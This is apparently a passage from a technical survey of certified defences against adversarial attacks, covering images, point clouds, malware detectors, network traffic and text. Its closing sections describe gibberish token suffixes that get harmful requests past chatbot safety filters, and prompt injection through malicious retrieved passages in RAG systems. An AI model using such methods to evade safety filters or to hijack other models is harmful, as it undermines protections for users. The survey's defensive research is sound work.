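Feature partition aggregation avoids random sampling. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, divide the pixels into $T$ groups that do not overlap and train a separate small model on each group. A changed pixel belongs to one group, so it can change only one vote. If the leading label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the answer is safe against

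$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changed pixels, ignoring a small correction for ties. For instance, with 115 models and a vote of 70 to 25, the answer is safe against any 22 changed pixels. The guarantee is exact and also covers changes to the same pixels in the training data.

A second voting rule holds a run-off between the two leading labels, in which every model votes for the one it scores higher, including models that first chose neither. On CIFAR-10 this raised the median certificate from 11 to 13 pixels, while the best version of randomised ablation reached 10. When both methods had a median of 10, Hammoudeh and Lowd's had a clean accuracy of 75.0%, against 64.7% for ablation. It took 7 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.4 seconds for ablation, because it runs 115 small models once each instead of one model 100,000 times.

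Hammoudeh and Lowd also compared their method with patch defences on CIFAR-10. The first two columns of figures cover rectangles of 24 pixels, from a single row to a single column:

| Certified accuracy | Worst rectangle | Best rectangle | 5-by-5 square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature partition aggregation | 41.6% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| Randomised ablation, improved | 37.3% | 37.3% | 36.4% |
| Derandomised smoothing | 0.0% | 72.7% | 57.7% |
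| BagCert | 43.1% | 60.2% | 60.0% |

The certificates in the first two rows hold for any arrangement of the pixels, including 24 separate dots. This generality lowers performance against a square patch by 17 to 19 percentage points, because Hammoudeh and Lowd spread each group's pixels evenly over the image. Every model then gets pixels from all parts of the image, but a 5-by-5 patch touches 25 groups. Compact groups would limit a patch to fewer votes, but each model would get only one small area of the image.

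Bound propagation can also certify against attacks that change scattered pixels. For each number in the first layer, Chiang and colleagues add up the $k$ largest absolute weights leading to it. This limits how far changing any $k$ pixels can move that number, and the remaining layers work as before. Against 10 changed pixels, this method certified 86.8% of MNIST images, compared with 29.2% for randomised ablation. On CIFAR-10, it certified 25.6%, compared with 45.0% for randomised ablation.

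### Small changes to every pixel

Both patch proofs require some copies of the image to be identical before and after the attack. If the attacker changes every pixel slightly, no band is untouched and no mask hides the whole change. All 224 votes could be wrong, and all 666 of PatchCleanser's masked copies could have different labels. Even a unanimous vote gives no protection, because the proofs assume nothing about how a faint change affects the base model's output.

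Randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise does not need the attacked and clean images to produce identical copies. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, almost any noisy copy of the attacked image could also have come from the clean one, so the attack can shift the vote only slightly.

The certified radius of 1.16 in the earlier example covers very little change per pixel in a large image. Changing every colour value of a 224-by-224 image by one of its 255 steps is a change of size 1.52, which is outside the radius. In a 32-by-32 image, every colour value can change by five steps and the total change is still within the radius.

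Certified detection is also possible for small changes. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this using the gap between a classifier's highest and second-highest scores. If a network's scores can change by at most $L$ times the change in the input, the gap after an attack of size $\epsilon$ that flips the label cannot exceed a limit proportional to $L\epsilon$. The system rejects every image whose gap is smaller than that limit.

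The proof needs a valid value of $L$, which is known only for specially built networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it for ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, their detectors rejected every attack tried within the limit, but only 62% to 82% of those rejections met the conditions for a certificate. For changes of up to 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images. Retraining the classifier on attacked images reduced this to 32.2%. Zhang and colleagues give a sticker on a stop sign as an example of the danger, but a sticker changes the image far too much for this kind of certificate to cover.

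### Patches and small changes together

No defence appears to be certified against both patches and small changes to the whole image. The nearest work, *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), covers two kinds of small change. It certifies each image once with uniform noise and once with Gaussian noise, then merges the two results. The certificate from uniform noise covers changes with a bounded $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of their absolute values), and the one from Gaussian noise covers changes with a bounded $\ell_2$ norm.

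A joint certificate could cover an attacker who uses either a patch or a faint change, or it could give a stronger guarantee that also covers an attacker who uses both at once. Two separate certificates for the same system would provide only the weaker guarantee, because a faint change might weaken the votes or masked predictions that protect against the patch.

PatchCleanser might provide the stronger guarantee, since its theorem holds for any base model, including a classifier smoothed with Gaussian noise. Suppose such a classifier gives the right label on all 666 masked copies of a clean image, each with a certified radius of at least $\epsilon$. A faint change of size $\epsilon$ would then leave all 666 labels unchanged, so the altered image would also meet PatchCleanser's condition, and adding a patch could not change the answer.

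The guarantee would hold with high probability instead of certainty, and the allowed chance of error would have to be divided among all the masked copies. With 10,000 noisy samples for each copy, certifying one image would take 6.66 million runs. The base model would also have to recognise images that are both noisy and partly hidden, and nobody appears to have measured how often it could.

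## Point clouds, program files, network traffic and combined inputs

Voting over parts of an image relies on the pixels sitting on a fixed grid, where changing one pixel leaves all the others in place. The points from a laser scanner have no fixed order, and an attacker may add or remove some of them. Inserting bytes into a program file moves every byte that follows. To use the voting proof on such data, a defence has to divide the input so that each change still affects only a few parts.

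### Point clouds

Each point in a cloud has three coordinates and sometimes a colour. The existing voting certificates cover attackers who can add, delete or move a limited number of points anywhere in the cloud, not just in one region. The sparse threat model similarly allows changes to a limited number of pixels anywhere in an image.

*PointGuard* (2021) classifies many random samples of $k$ points and takes a vote, as randomised ablation does with pixels. On ModelNet40, a collection of computer-drawn objects in 40 classes, it certified 69.7% of objects against 30 moved points with $k = 16$. An ordinary attack that could also move 30 points reduced the accuracy of an undefended classifier to zero. PointGuard's guarantee, like that of randomised ablation, holds only with high probability.

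Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, replaced the random samples with fixed groups, which makes the guarantee exact. Numbering the points and dealing them out in order would not work, because one extra point at the start would renumber all the rest. PointCert uses each point's own coordinates instead:

1. Write the point's coordinates as a string of text and apply a hash function, which turns any text into a large number that looks random.
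2. Divide that number by 400. The remainder is the number of the point's group.
3. Classify every group that contains at least one point, and return the label with the most votes.

Adding or deleting a point changes only the group that its coordinates select. Moving a point can change two groups, because its new coordinates may put it in a different group. As with Hammoudeh and Lowd's groups of pixels, the answer is safe if the number of changed groups is at most half the winning label's lead, ignoring ties. A vote of 300 to 100 is therefore safe against 100 added points or 50 moved ones.

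The hash function does not have to be secret. An attacker can nudge a point until it falls into any group, but the move still affects only two groups. The hash function is used to keep the groups similar in size. When Zhang, Jia and colleagues grouped points by the average of their coordinates instead, the sizes varied more and certified accuracy fell.

On ModelNet40, PointCert certified 79% of objects against any 50 added, deleted or moved points out of 10,000. The base model has to recognise an object from a group of only about 25 points, and training it on such groups gave the best results. When the base model was an ordinary classifier, adding a second network to fill in the missing points also helped, but less.

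In the same comparison, PointGuard certified no objects against 50 changed points, but the chosen sample size made this inevitable. Zhang, Jia and colleagues used samples of 256 points so that both methods had similar accuracy without an attack. At that size, 73% of samples contain at least one of 50 moved points, so even a unanimous vote cannot be certified. With samples of 25 points, only 12% would contain one, and certification would require a lead of about 24 percentage points. PointCert requires a lead of 50 percentage points, because a moved point can affect two groups. PointCert's advantages are an exact guarantee and a fixed number of runs, which take about half a second per object. PointGuard's random samples also work better when an attacker deletes thousands of points, because they keep their size while PointCert's groups shrink.

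Fifty points are 0.5% of the cloud, so an object attached to the target could easily exceed the limit if it is close to the scanner. Rotating the target is also outside the threat model because it changes the coordinates of every point.

### Program files

A malware detector that reads raw bytes treats a program as one long sequence. The closest equivalent of a patch is a run of neighbouring bytes that the attacker overwrites. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DRSM*, applied derandomised smoothing to MalConv, a network that reads up to 2 megabytes of a file. DRSM cuts this input into $n$ windows of equal size that do not overlap, classifies each one as malware or harmless, and takes a majority vote. Overwriting $p$ neighbouring bytes affects at most

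$$\Delta=\left\lceil\frac{p}{w}\right\rceil+1$$

windows of $w$ bytes, and the file has a certificate if the right label leads by more than $2\Delta$ votes. Ties count as malware, so for malware a lead of exactly $2\Delta$ is enough.

| Windows | Clean accuracy | Certified, patch no larger than one window | Certified, patch of 240 kilobytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 40.9% | 40.9% |
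| 12 | 95.9% | 46.2% | 32.9% |
| 16 | 93.3% | 49.2% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 91.2% | 52.7% | 38.8% |
| 24 | 90.2% | 54.0% | 45.1% |

Undefended MalConv has a clean accuracy of 98.6%. In the third column, certified accuracy appears to rise steadily with more windows, but the windows, and so the patches, also become smaller. For a patch of fixed size, eight windows give almost as high a certified accuracy as 24 and reduce clean accuracy much less.

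Short files limit all these results. A 700-kilobyte program fills only three of DRSM's eight windows. DRSM ignores windows that contain only padding, so the program gets at most three votes and cannot reach the four-vote lead that a certificate requires.

### Why inserted bytes are harder

Overwriting arbitrary bytes usually breaks a program, so malware authors prefer to add new ones. Adding bytes at the end leaves the earlier windows unchanged, but inserting them near the beginning shifts every later byte. For example, if a file is split into the four-byte windows ABCD EFGH IJKL, inserting X at the front gives XABC DEFG HIJK L. This one byte changes every window, so the bound $\Delta$ no longer holds.

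Saha and colleagues include insertion in their threat model, but their proof counts only the windows that the attacker's bytes occupy. They suggest that shifting may explain the success of an attack that enlarges a Windows program's header. Of the malware files that each model detected before the attack, 98% evaded undefended MalConv afterwards, 72% evaded DRSM with four windows and 78% evaded DRSM with eight. An attack that added bytes at the end of the file succeeded on only 10% of files with four windows and 7% with eight. The header attack rarely worked against DRSM with 16 or more windows, but no proof explains this, and Saha and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to alter every window.

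In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) align the chunks of a Windows program with its sections. Such a program consists of a header and several sections, such as one for code and one for data. Before cutting the file into chunks, the defence pads the header and each section with zeros until its length is a multiple of the chunk size. Each section then starts a new chunk, and a section that the attacker inserts gets its own chunks. Later sections move by a whole number of chunks, so the contents and votes of their chunks stay the same.

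Adding a chunk also does less harm than overwriting one, which can cut the right label's lead by two votes. A new chunk can only add a vote for the wrong label, which cuts the lead by one. The effect is visible in these results for one detector with chunks of 1,024 bytes and a clean accuracy of 96.5%:

| Attacker's bytes, as a share of the original file | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
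| Certified accuracy, overwritten | 93.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 0% | – |
| Certified accuracy, inserted | 95.5% | 94.5% | 89.9% | 87.5% | 48.0% |

These figures are far higher than DRSM's, partly because the chunks are small and partly because the maximum patch size is proportional to the file size. A 10% patch in a 100-kilobyte program is 10 kilobytes, while the limit in DRSM's table is 240 kilobytes regardless of file size.

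The insertion theorem needs a small correction. It requires a lead of $\Delta$, counting one lost vote for each affected chunk, but changing an existing chunk's vote reduces the lead by two. Suppose a file has ten chunks of 512 bytes, with one byte free at the end, and malware leads by 6 votes to 4. Appending 512 bytes gives $\Delta=2$, so the file counts as certified. But the attacker can use the free byte to change the last chunk's vote, which ties the vote at 5 to 5, and the other 511 bytes to create an eleventh chunk that votes "harmless", so "harmless" wins by 6 to 5. Every existing chunk that changes must therefore count twice, including the header, which has to list any new section. In a file with hundreds of chunks, this should make little difference to the results.

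Alignment also depends on where the attacker inserts code, because an insertion in the middle of a section still shifts the rest of that section. The defence must also find the section boundaries from information in the file, which the attacker may have altered. The certificate therefore covers new content at section boundaries only if the old boundaries stay where they were.

*RS-Del* (2023) covers attacks that insert bytes anywhere in a file. It deletes random bytes from many copies of the file, closes the gaps and classifies each copy. If the deletions remove every inserted byte, the remaining bytes could equally have come from the original file, so the shift caused by the insertion disappears. The certificate covers attacks up to a given edit distance, which is the number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements. Gibert and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 91% at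 a distance of 128 bytes, but common attacks add thousands of bytes.

They also tested an attack that puts up to 10,000 bytes at the end of a file and in unused gaps between sections. On 500 malware files, RS-Del's detection rate with MalConv fell from 97.8% to 73.8%. Chunk voting's detection rate with the same network fell only from 96.8% to 95.8%, with 95.4% certified. This test does not show which method would do better against a few dozen bytes inserted inside a section.

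### Network traffic

A network flow is a sequence of packets with lengths and arrival times. An attacker can disguise a flow by padding packets, delaying them or inserting dummy packets. Padding and delays can affect every packet, so a defence that takes a vote over parts of the flow may have no unaltered parts to use. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses random noise to certify traffic classifiers against such changes. It treats padding and delays as numerical changes, and dummy packets as discrete ones. The method works with different model architectures and flow representations.

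*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise to numerical features of the traffic and certifies predictions against changes with a small $\ell_2$ norm. In its tests, accuracy under attack was always above certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. This is a weak check of the certificate, because the attacks were designed on a different model. A certificate for features also has to be restated in terms of packets before it describes a real attacker, because one dummy packet can change a flow's packet count, average length and timing at once.

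### Sampling each input separately

Some models combine several kinds of input, such as a camera image with a depth image, or video with sound. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, extended random sampling to these models. The attacker may change up to $r_i$ elements of input $i$, where an element can be a pixel, a video frame, an audio frame or a point. MMCert keeps $k_i$ of the $n_i$ elements of each input, classifies the combined sample, repeats this many times and takes a vote. The share of combined samples that contain no changed element is

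$$q=\prod_i\frac{\binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}}{\binom{n_i}{k_i}}.$$

The answer is safe if the leading label's probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than $2(1-q)$. Similar formulas cover added and deleted elements.

Sampling each input separately lets the defender choose how much of each to reveal. One test used RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors expressing eight emotions. MMCert kept 5 of each recording's 108 video frames and 1,000 of its 79,380 audio frames. If the attacker changes eight video frames and eight audio frames, 68% of video samples and 90% of audio samples avoid the changes, so $q$ is 0.61. MMCert certified more than 40% of the recordings. Randomised ablation certified none when the two inputs were merged into one list, because it then has to keep the same share of both on average.

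Both methods were close to a limit set by the number of samples, which makes the difference between them look larger than it is. Wang, Fu and colleagues drew 100 samples per recording. At their confidence level, even 100 identical answers prove only that the probability of that answer is at least about 0.914. Merged ablation would have needed a higher probability. MMCert reached the same limit at ten changed frames of each kind, where the required lead is 0.927 and its certified accuracy was zero. Drawing more samples might restore some certificates.

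The protection for sound is also much weaker than "eight frames" suggests, because eight audio frames last less than half a millisecond. At the usual 30 video frames per second, each recording lasts 3.6 seconds, so an audio frame is 1/22,050 of a second. A half-second burst of noise would change about 11,000 audio frames, and practically no sample of 1,000 frames would avoid them all.

The same formula could cover a patch if each vote used one band of the image instead of scattered pixels, though nobody appears to have tested this. In the earlier example of 25-pixel bands, a 42-pixel patch leaves 158 of 224 bands untouched, so the image's factor in $q$ would be 0.71. The other input's factor would then have to be above 0.71 to keep $q$ above one half.

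### Why separate certificates do not add up

Certifying the image and the text of a post separately does not guarantee that the post is safe against changes to both. For example, a filter might block any post whose picture shows a weapon or whose caption mentions one. If a post does both, an attacker who changes only the picture or only the caption can't get it through, because the unchanged part still triggers the filter, but an attacker who changes both can.

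Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that the problem also affects the mathematics of randomised smoothing. The smoothed model's score is the share of noisy copies that the base model labels "unsafe". The certificate is calculated for the worst base model with that score, which labels only the copies that the attack makes rarest as "unsafe".

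In their counterexample, the noisy text has two possible forms and the noisy image varies continuously. The attack makes one form of the text much more common relative to the other. How rare a combined copy becomes depends on the text and the image together, so the same image may put a copy among the rarest with one text but not with the other. Separate certificates for text and images use one cut-off for all texts and another for all images, and no such pair of cut-offs picks out the rarest combined copies.

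For example, suppose an attack changes the shares of two text forms from 50% each to 25% and 75%, and the attacker can also shift the image by half the standard deviation of its noise. From a starting score of 0.90, the text attack alone can lower the score to 0.85 at worst, the image attack alone to 0.78, and both together to 0.73. With a threshold of 0.75, both separate certificates hold but the joint guarantee fails.

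### The joint certificate

Hybrid randomised smoothing, the method of Delattre and colleagues, replaces random words in the text, adds Gaussian noise to the image and ranks the combined copies directly. Let $P(z)$ be the probability of noisy text $z$ before the attack, $P'(z)$ its probability afterwards, and $\gamma(z)=P'(z)/P(z)$. For an image change of size $r$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the certificate first finds the cut-off $t$ for which

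$$\sum_z P(z)\,\Phi(a_z)=p_A,\qquad a_z=\frac{r}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{r}\ln\frac{t}{\gamma(z)},$$

where $p_A$ is the score before the attack. The lowest possible score under that attack is then

$$\sum_z P'(z)\,\Phi\!\left(a_z-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

The certificate takes the lowest result over all allowed changes to the text. If the text does not change, every $\gamma(z)$ is 1 and the formula becomes the usual one for Gaussian noise. With text alone, moving the cut-off makes the first sum jump, because many copies can have the same ratio. The image noise removes these jumps, so a simple search finds the one correct cut-off.

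Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a model that classifies combinations of text and images as safe or unsafe. They selected 400 examples from Hateful Memes in which the text and the image are each harmless but the combination is not. One has the caption "Look how many people love you", which is hateful only with its picture. The attacker wants an unsafe example to be classified as safe, and may append words to the text and slightly change the image.

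On a subset of 100 examples, the joint certificate covered an average image change of size 3.76 together with one appended token, a word or piece of a word. Smoothing the image alone covered 3.99 but no change to the text. The joint certificate covered 3.07 appended tokens on average, against 3.26 for smoothing the text alone. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the joint certificate covered 0.33 replacements on average, against 1.02 for smoothing the text alone. Computing one certificate took about 500 seconds on a powerful graphics processor.

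Like other certificates based on Gaussian noise, this one does not cover patches, because an image change of size 3.76 can completely alter only 14 colour values, or fewer than five pixels.

The guarantee also depends on a very low threshold. The system calls an input unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or about one in 21,700, are judged unsafe. A filter would need about 65,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one "unsafe" answer at that rate. It would also have to block harmless posts that produce "unsafe" answers at this rate, but the main results include only unsafe examples, so they don't measure how often that would happen. In an adaptive attack within the certified limits, the average share of "safe" answers reached 74%. The certificate held, but an ordinary majority vote would have let the posts through.

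Delattre and colleagues also tried MMCert's approach on about 100 of these examples, sampling words and image patches separately. It certified none. The average share of "unsafe" answers fell from 100% to 12% when they kept half of each input, and to 5.6% when they kept a fifth. Keeping all of either input and a fifth of the other did not help. If the harm depends on two particular words and two parts of the picture, a sample with half of each input contains all four only about one time in sixteen.

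This comparison seems to use a normal majority threshold for sampling, since 12% is far above 0.0046%. But the low threshold would probably not help with many examples. When each sample keeps half the words, one changed word appears in half the samples, so the original score must be above 50% to guarantee that any "unsafe" answers remain. When each sample keeps a fifth of the words, the score must be above 20%. The average scores were well below both limits. Sampling suits inputs such as emotion recordings, where many frames contain the same evidence. Adding noise to the image and replacing only appended words preserves more of the connection between a caption and its picture than sampling does.

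## Text and language models

A defence can also hide some of the words in a text and vote over the predictions made from the rest. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, did this for classifiers that sort texts by topic or sentiment. Their method, RanMASK, applies to words the randomised ablation that Levine and Feizi developed for scattered pixels.

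The attacker may replace or misspell a limited number of words. As with pixels, the certificate depends on $\Delta$, the share of copies that show at least one altered word. Suppose a news item has 44 words and each copy shows four. Five replaced words then affect 39% of the copies, so the right label is safe if its probability on the clean text is above 0.89. Seven replaced words would affect more than half the copies, which makes a certificate impossible.

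With the language model RoBERTa as the base model, RanMASK classified 91.1% of news items correctly with 90% of their words hidden, and the median certificate covered five words. Sentiment was harder, and the best median certificate for sentences from the SST2 dataset covered two words. It required hiding at least 70% of the words, which lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 83.3%. Many words in a news item indicate its topic, but the sentiment of a sentence may depend on a single word. Each prediction takes 1,000 runs of the base model, and each certificate takes 5,000 more.

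The certificates depend on an approximation that is not always valid. Zeng and colleagues multiply $\Delta$ by a factor $\beta$, the share of the affected copies that the model labelled correctly before the attack. Their theorem is correct, but they approximate $\beta$ with the model's accuracy over all copies. The true value depends on which words the attacker picks, and an attacker would pick the most important one.

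Suppose there are two labels and each copy shows a fifth of the words. The model is right on every copy that shows a certain word and on 60% of the others, so it is right on 68% overall. The shortcut gives a lower bound of 0.68 − 0.68 × 0.2, or about 0.54, so the text counts as certified. But replacing that one word could make the model wrong on every copy that shows it, which would reduce the right label's share to 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. Setting $\beta$ to 1 makes the proof sound. In the news example, the shortcut lowers the required probability from 0.89 to 0.83, so some of the published certificates may not hold after this correction.

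RanMASK's proof covers replaced words but not inserted or deleted ones. Replacing a word can also change the right answer, as when "love" becomes "hate" in a film review. The theorem allows only changes that preserve the meaning, but the calculation does not apply this limit. A certificate that covers replacing any two words may therefore mean that the classifier would still call a review positive after the replacements had made it negative. *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking in the same way to protect models that rank documents.

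### Erasing parts of a prompt

Chatbots often have a safety filter, a classifier that decides whether a user's request is harmful. An attacker can get a harmful request past it by adding a string of tokens that looks like gibberish. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, defend against this with a procedure called erase-and-check. If the attacker can add at most $d$ tokens to the end of a prompt, the procedure works as follows:

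1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to $d$.
3. Call the prompt harmful if the filter finds any of these versions harmful.

One of the shortened versions is the attacker's original request. As in ObjectSeeker, a detection in a single copy is enough, so if the filter recognises the original request as harmful, erase-and-check does too, whatever the attacker added. This rule works because Kumar and colleagues guarantee only that harmful requests are still labelled harmful. They don't protect harmless requests in the same way, because nobody gains much by making them look harmful.

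The certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. It was 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task. These figures are the same for every value of $d$. They don't measure accuracy on harmless requests, so a filter that labelled everything harmful would score 100%. The only drawbacks of a larger $d$ are more false alarms and more computation.

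With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version about 2%. Each additional check is another chance for an error, and erasing words can make a harmless sentence harmful, as when "do not" is removed from "Make sure the children do not drink bleach". Kumar and colleagues reduced such errors by training DistilBERT on shortened versions of harmless prompts.

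The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. A prompt of 50 tokens, including the attacker's, needs 21 checks if the attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end, and 811 if those tokens may form one block anywhere. If the attacker may scatter up to six tokens through the prompt, it needs about 18 million checks. In the tests, DistilBERT averaged 0.3 seconds per prompt for one block of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for six scattered tokens.

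Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions still caught more than 90% of attacked prompts in one test, but it gives no guarantee, because it may skip the version that the certificate depends on. The certificate does not cover an attacker who rewords the request or wraps it in a role-playing script longer than $d$ tokens. Filters that read images as well as text need a joint certificate, such as the one by Delattre and colleagues.

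### Isolating retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages that a search engine has found. Anyone who gets a page into the search results can add text to the model's input. The page may state a false answer or contain an instruction to the model (prompt injection).

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a certified defence based on voting over parts. The language model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage, so a malicious passage can corrupt only one answer. An aggregation rule then combines the answers. Xiang and Mittal, two of RobustRAG's designers, had both worked on PatchCleanser.

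The attacker may insert $k'$ passages with any content at any rank among the top $k$ results, and knows everything about the defence. Each inserted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked one. Let $P$ be the original list of passages and $\mathcal{A}(P)$ the set of lists the attacker can produce from it. If $M$ scores an answer against a reference answer $a$, and $r(P')$ is the system's answer from list $P'$, the certificate is a lower bound on quality:

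$$M(r(P'),a)\ge\tau\quad\text{for all }P'\in\mathcal{A}(P).$$

For a factual question, $M$ is 1 if the reference answer appears in the response and 0 otherwise. The certified accuracy is the average of $\tau$ over a set of questions.

Multiple-choice questions need only a majority vote. If one of ten passages is malicious, the leading choice is safe when it is more than one vote ahead among the other nine. Free text is harder because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest". Grouping answers by meaning could let the malicious answer affect how the system counts the others, so Xiang and colleagues designed two rules that limit its influence.

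### Counting keywords

The first rule extracts the informative words and short phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. A keyword counts once per answer, however often it appears there. The rule ignores answers of "I don't know" and keeps every keyword with a count of at least

$$\mu=\min(\alpha n,\beta),$$

where $n$ is the number of remaining answers. For short questions, the main settings are $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=3$. Finally, the language model answers the question again from the kept keywords alone, in alphabetical order and without any passages.

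Suppose the question is which city hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics, and one of the ten passages is malicious. Of the nine original passages, six produce answers containing "Barcelona", one produces "Seville" and two produce "I don't know". Two of the Barcelona answers also mention Spain and one mentions Catalonia. If the malicious passage also produces an answer, $n$ is 8 and the threshold is 1.6.

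| Keyword | Count without the malicious answer | Can the attacker decide whether it is kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 6 | no, always kept |
| Spain | 2 | no, always kept |
| Catalonia | 1 | yes |
| Seville | 1 | yes |
| Madrid | 0 | no, never kept |

The attacker can raise any count by one but cannot lower any. An answer of "Madrid" therefore has no effect, while an answer of "Seville" brings that word over the threshold. The final prompt always contains "Barcelona" and "Spain" and may contain either, both or neither of the two uncertain words, so there are four possible prompts. If the malicious passage leads to "I don't know" instead, the threshold is 1.4 and the prompt is still one of these four. The certification procedure runs the model on all four and takes the lowest score. If the model answers "Barcelona" every time, the question is certified. When more than 15 keywords are uncertain,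 the procedure skips these runs and sets $\tau$ to zero.

The argument holds only if the threshold is higher than the number of malicious answers. If only four of the nine original passages had led to an answer, $n$ would be 5 and the threshold exactly 1, so "Madrid" would be kept after appearing once. The published procedure lists only keywords from the original answers, so it misses this case. An implementation should not issue a certificate when the threshold is no higher than the number of malicious answers. The reported certified accuracies may include some such questions.

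### Adding up next-word probabilities

Keywords lose too much information when the answer is a paragraph, so the second rule chooses each token as the model generates the answer. Separately for each passage, the model computes the probability of every possible next token given the question, that passage and the text so far. The rule adds up each token's probabilities over all passages. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than $\eta$, the rule chooses the token with the highest total. Otherwise it uses the token that the model would generate without any passages, which the attacker cannot control directly.

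A probability cannot exceed 1, so one malicious passage can change the gap between two tokens by at most 1. For short answers, $\eta$ is 0, and every token needs a lead of more than 1 in summed probability over the nine original passages. A sum of 6.1 for "Barcelona" against 1.2 for "Seville" is safe. If the lead is 1 or less at any step, the proof fails, because the attacker could choose the next token and steer everything after it.

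For longer texts, Xiang and colleagues also tried $\eta=4$. With one malicious passage, there are then three cases:

- If the lead is above 5, the system always writes the leading token.
- If it is above 3 but no more than 5, the attacker can choose between the leading token and the one the model would write without passages.
- If it is 3 or less, the system always writes the token chosen without passages.

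The attacker cannot introduce a new token. The certification procedure follows both branches wherever the attacker has a choice, collects every text that can result and takes the lowest score. Some biographies had over a thousand possible texts. For one of the less cautious settings, Xiang and colleagues scored a random 100 of them, so those results are estimates rather than proofs.

### What RobustRAG certifies

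The following results are for keyword counting with ten passages from Google Search, one of them malicious. RealtimeQA contains questions about recent news. GPT-3.5 graded each biography from 0 to 100 against a reference that GPT-4 had written from Wikipedia.

| Task and model | No passages | Undefended, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B | 8% | 69% | 71% | 38% |
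| RealtimeQA, Llama 2 7B | 2% | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, GPT-3.5 | 2% | 65.4% | 56.4% | 37.8% |
| Biographies, Mistral-7B | 59.4 | 78.4 | 64.8 | 46.6 |
| Biographies, Llama 2 7B | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| Biographies, GPT-3.5 | 12.6 | 76.6 | 59.4 | 24.0 |

With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, RobustRAG did not lower clean accuracy. It scored two points higher than the undefended system, a difference of only two questions out of 100. One malicious passage with an injected instruction lowered the undefended system's accuracy from 69% to 5%, while RobustRAG's was 72% under the same attack. Only its certified accuracy of 38% is guaranteed for every possible malicious passage.

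On the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, the majority vote certified 71% of questions with Mistral-7B, so the search results often contain enough good passages to outvote a malicious one. Much of the drop to 38% probably comes from combining free text, although the listed choices also make the questions easier.

The column without passages is a useful baseline because malicious pages cannot affect a model that reads none. For biographies with Mistral-7B, this baseline scores 59.4, above both the certified 46.6 and the 51.2 that the probability rule reaches at $\eta=4$. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, Mistral-7B answered 30% correctly from memory, while RobustRAG certified 26% with keywords and 29% with probabilities. In these cases, switching off the search gives a higher guaranteed score, and RobustRAG's advantage is its higher score when nobody attacks. The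 certificate is much more useful for recent news, which the model cannot know from memory.

An attacker who can rewrite existing passages is stronger, because they can replace the most useful ones instead of pushing out the last. With slightly different settings, allowing such rewrites lowered certified accuracy on RealtimeQA from 38% to 28% for keywords and from 37% to 23% for probabilities.

RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as the undefended system. This overhead is modest for a certified defence because each of the ten runs processes one short passage instead of all ten. Certification takes far longer, and it needs the reference answer and a list of passages known to be clean, so a user can't run it on a new question.

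### When isolation fails

RobustRAG can work only if the useful passages outnumber the malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that otherwise even a person could not tell from the passages which answer is right. With ten passages, the certified accuracy for multiple-choice questions was still above 50% when three were malicious, but it fell to zero at five. Irrelevant passages don't help, so if only one page on the web answers an obscure question correctly, one false page is enough to match it, and an attacker can publish several.

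RobustRAG does not change the search step, so it does not reduce the number of malicious passages that reach the model. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) defends the search step and gives a sufficient condition for one of its methods to be robust.

Isolating passages also makes it harder to answer questions that need information from more than one. For example, a system asked where a film's director was born may need one page that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. Neither page is enough alone, so the model may answer "I don't know" for both. Putting several passages in each group helps only if the right ones are in the same group, and one malicious passage can then corrupt the whole group's answer. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones. A certificate for the final answer would then have to hold at every step, because if the system got the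 director wrong, it would search the wrong pages for the birthplace.

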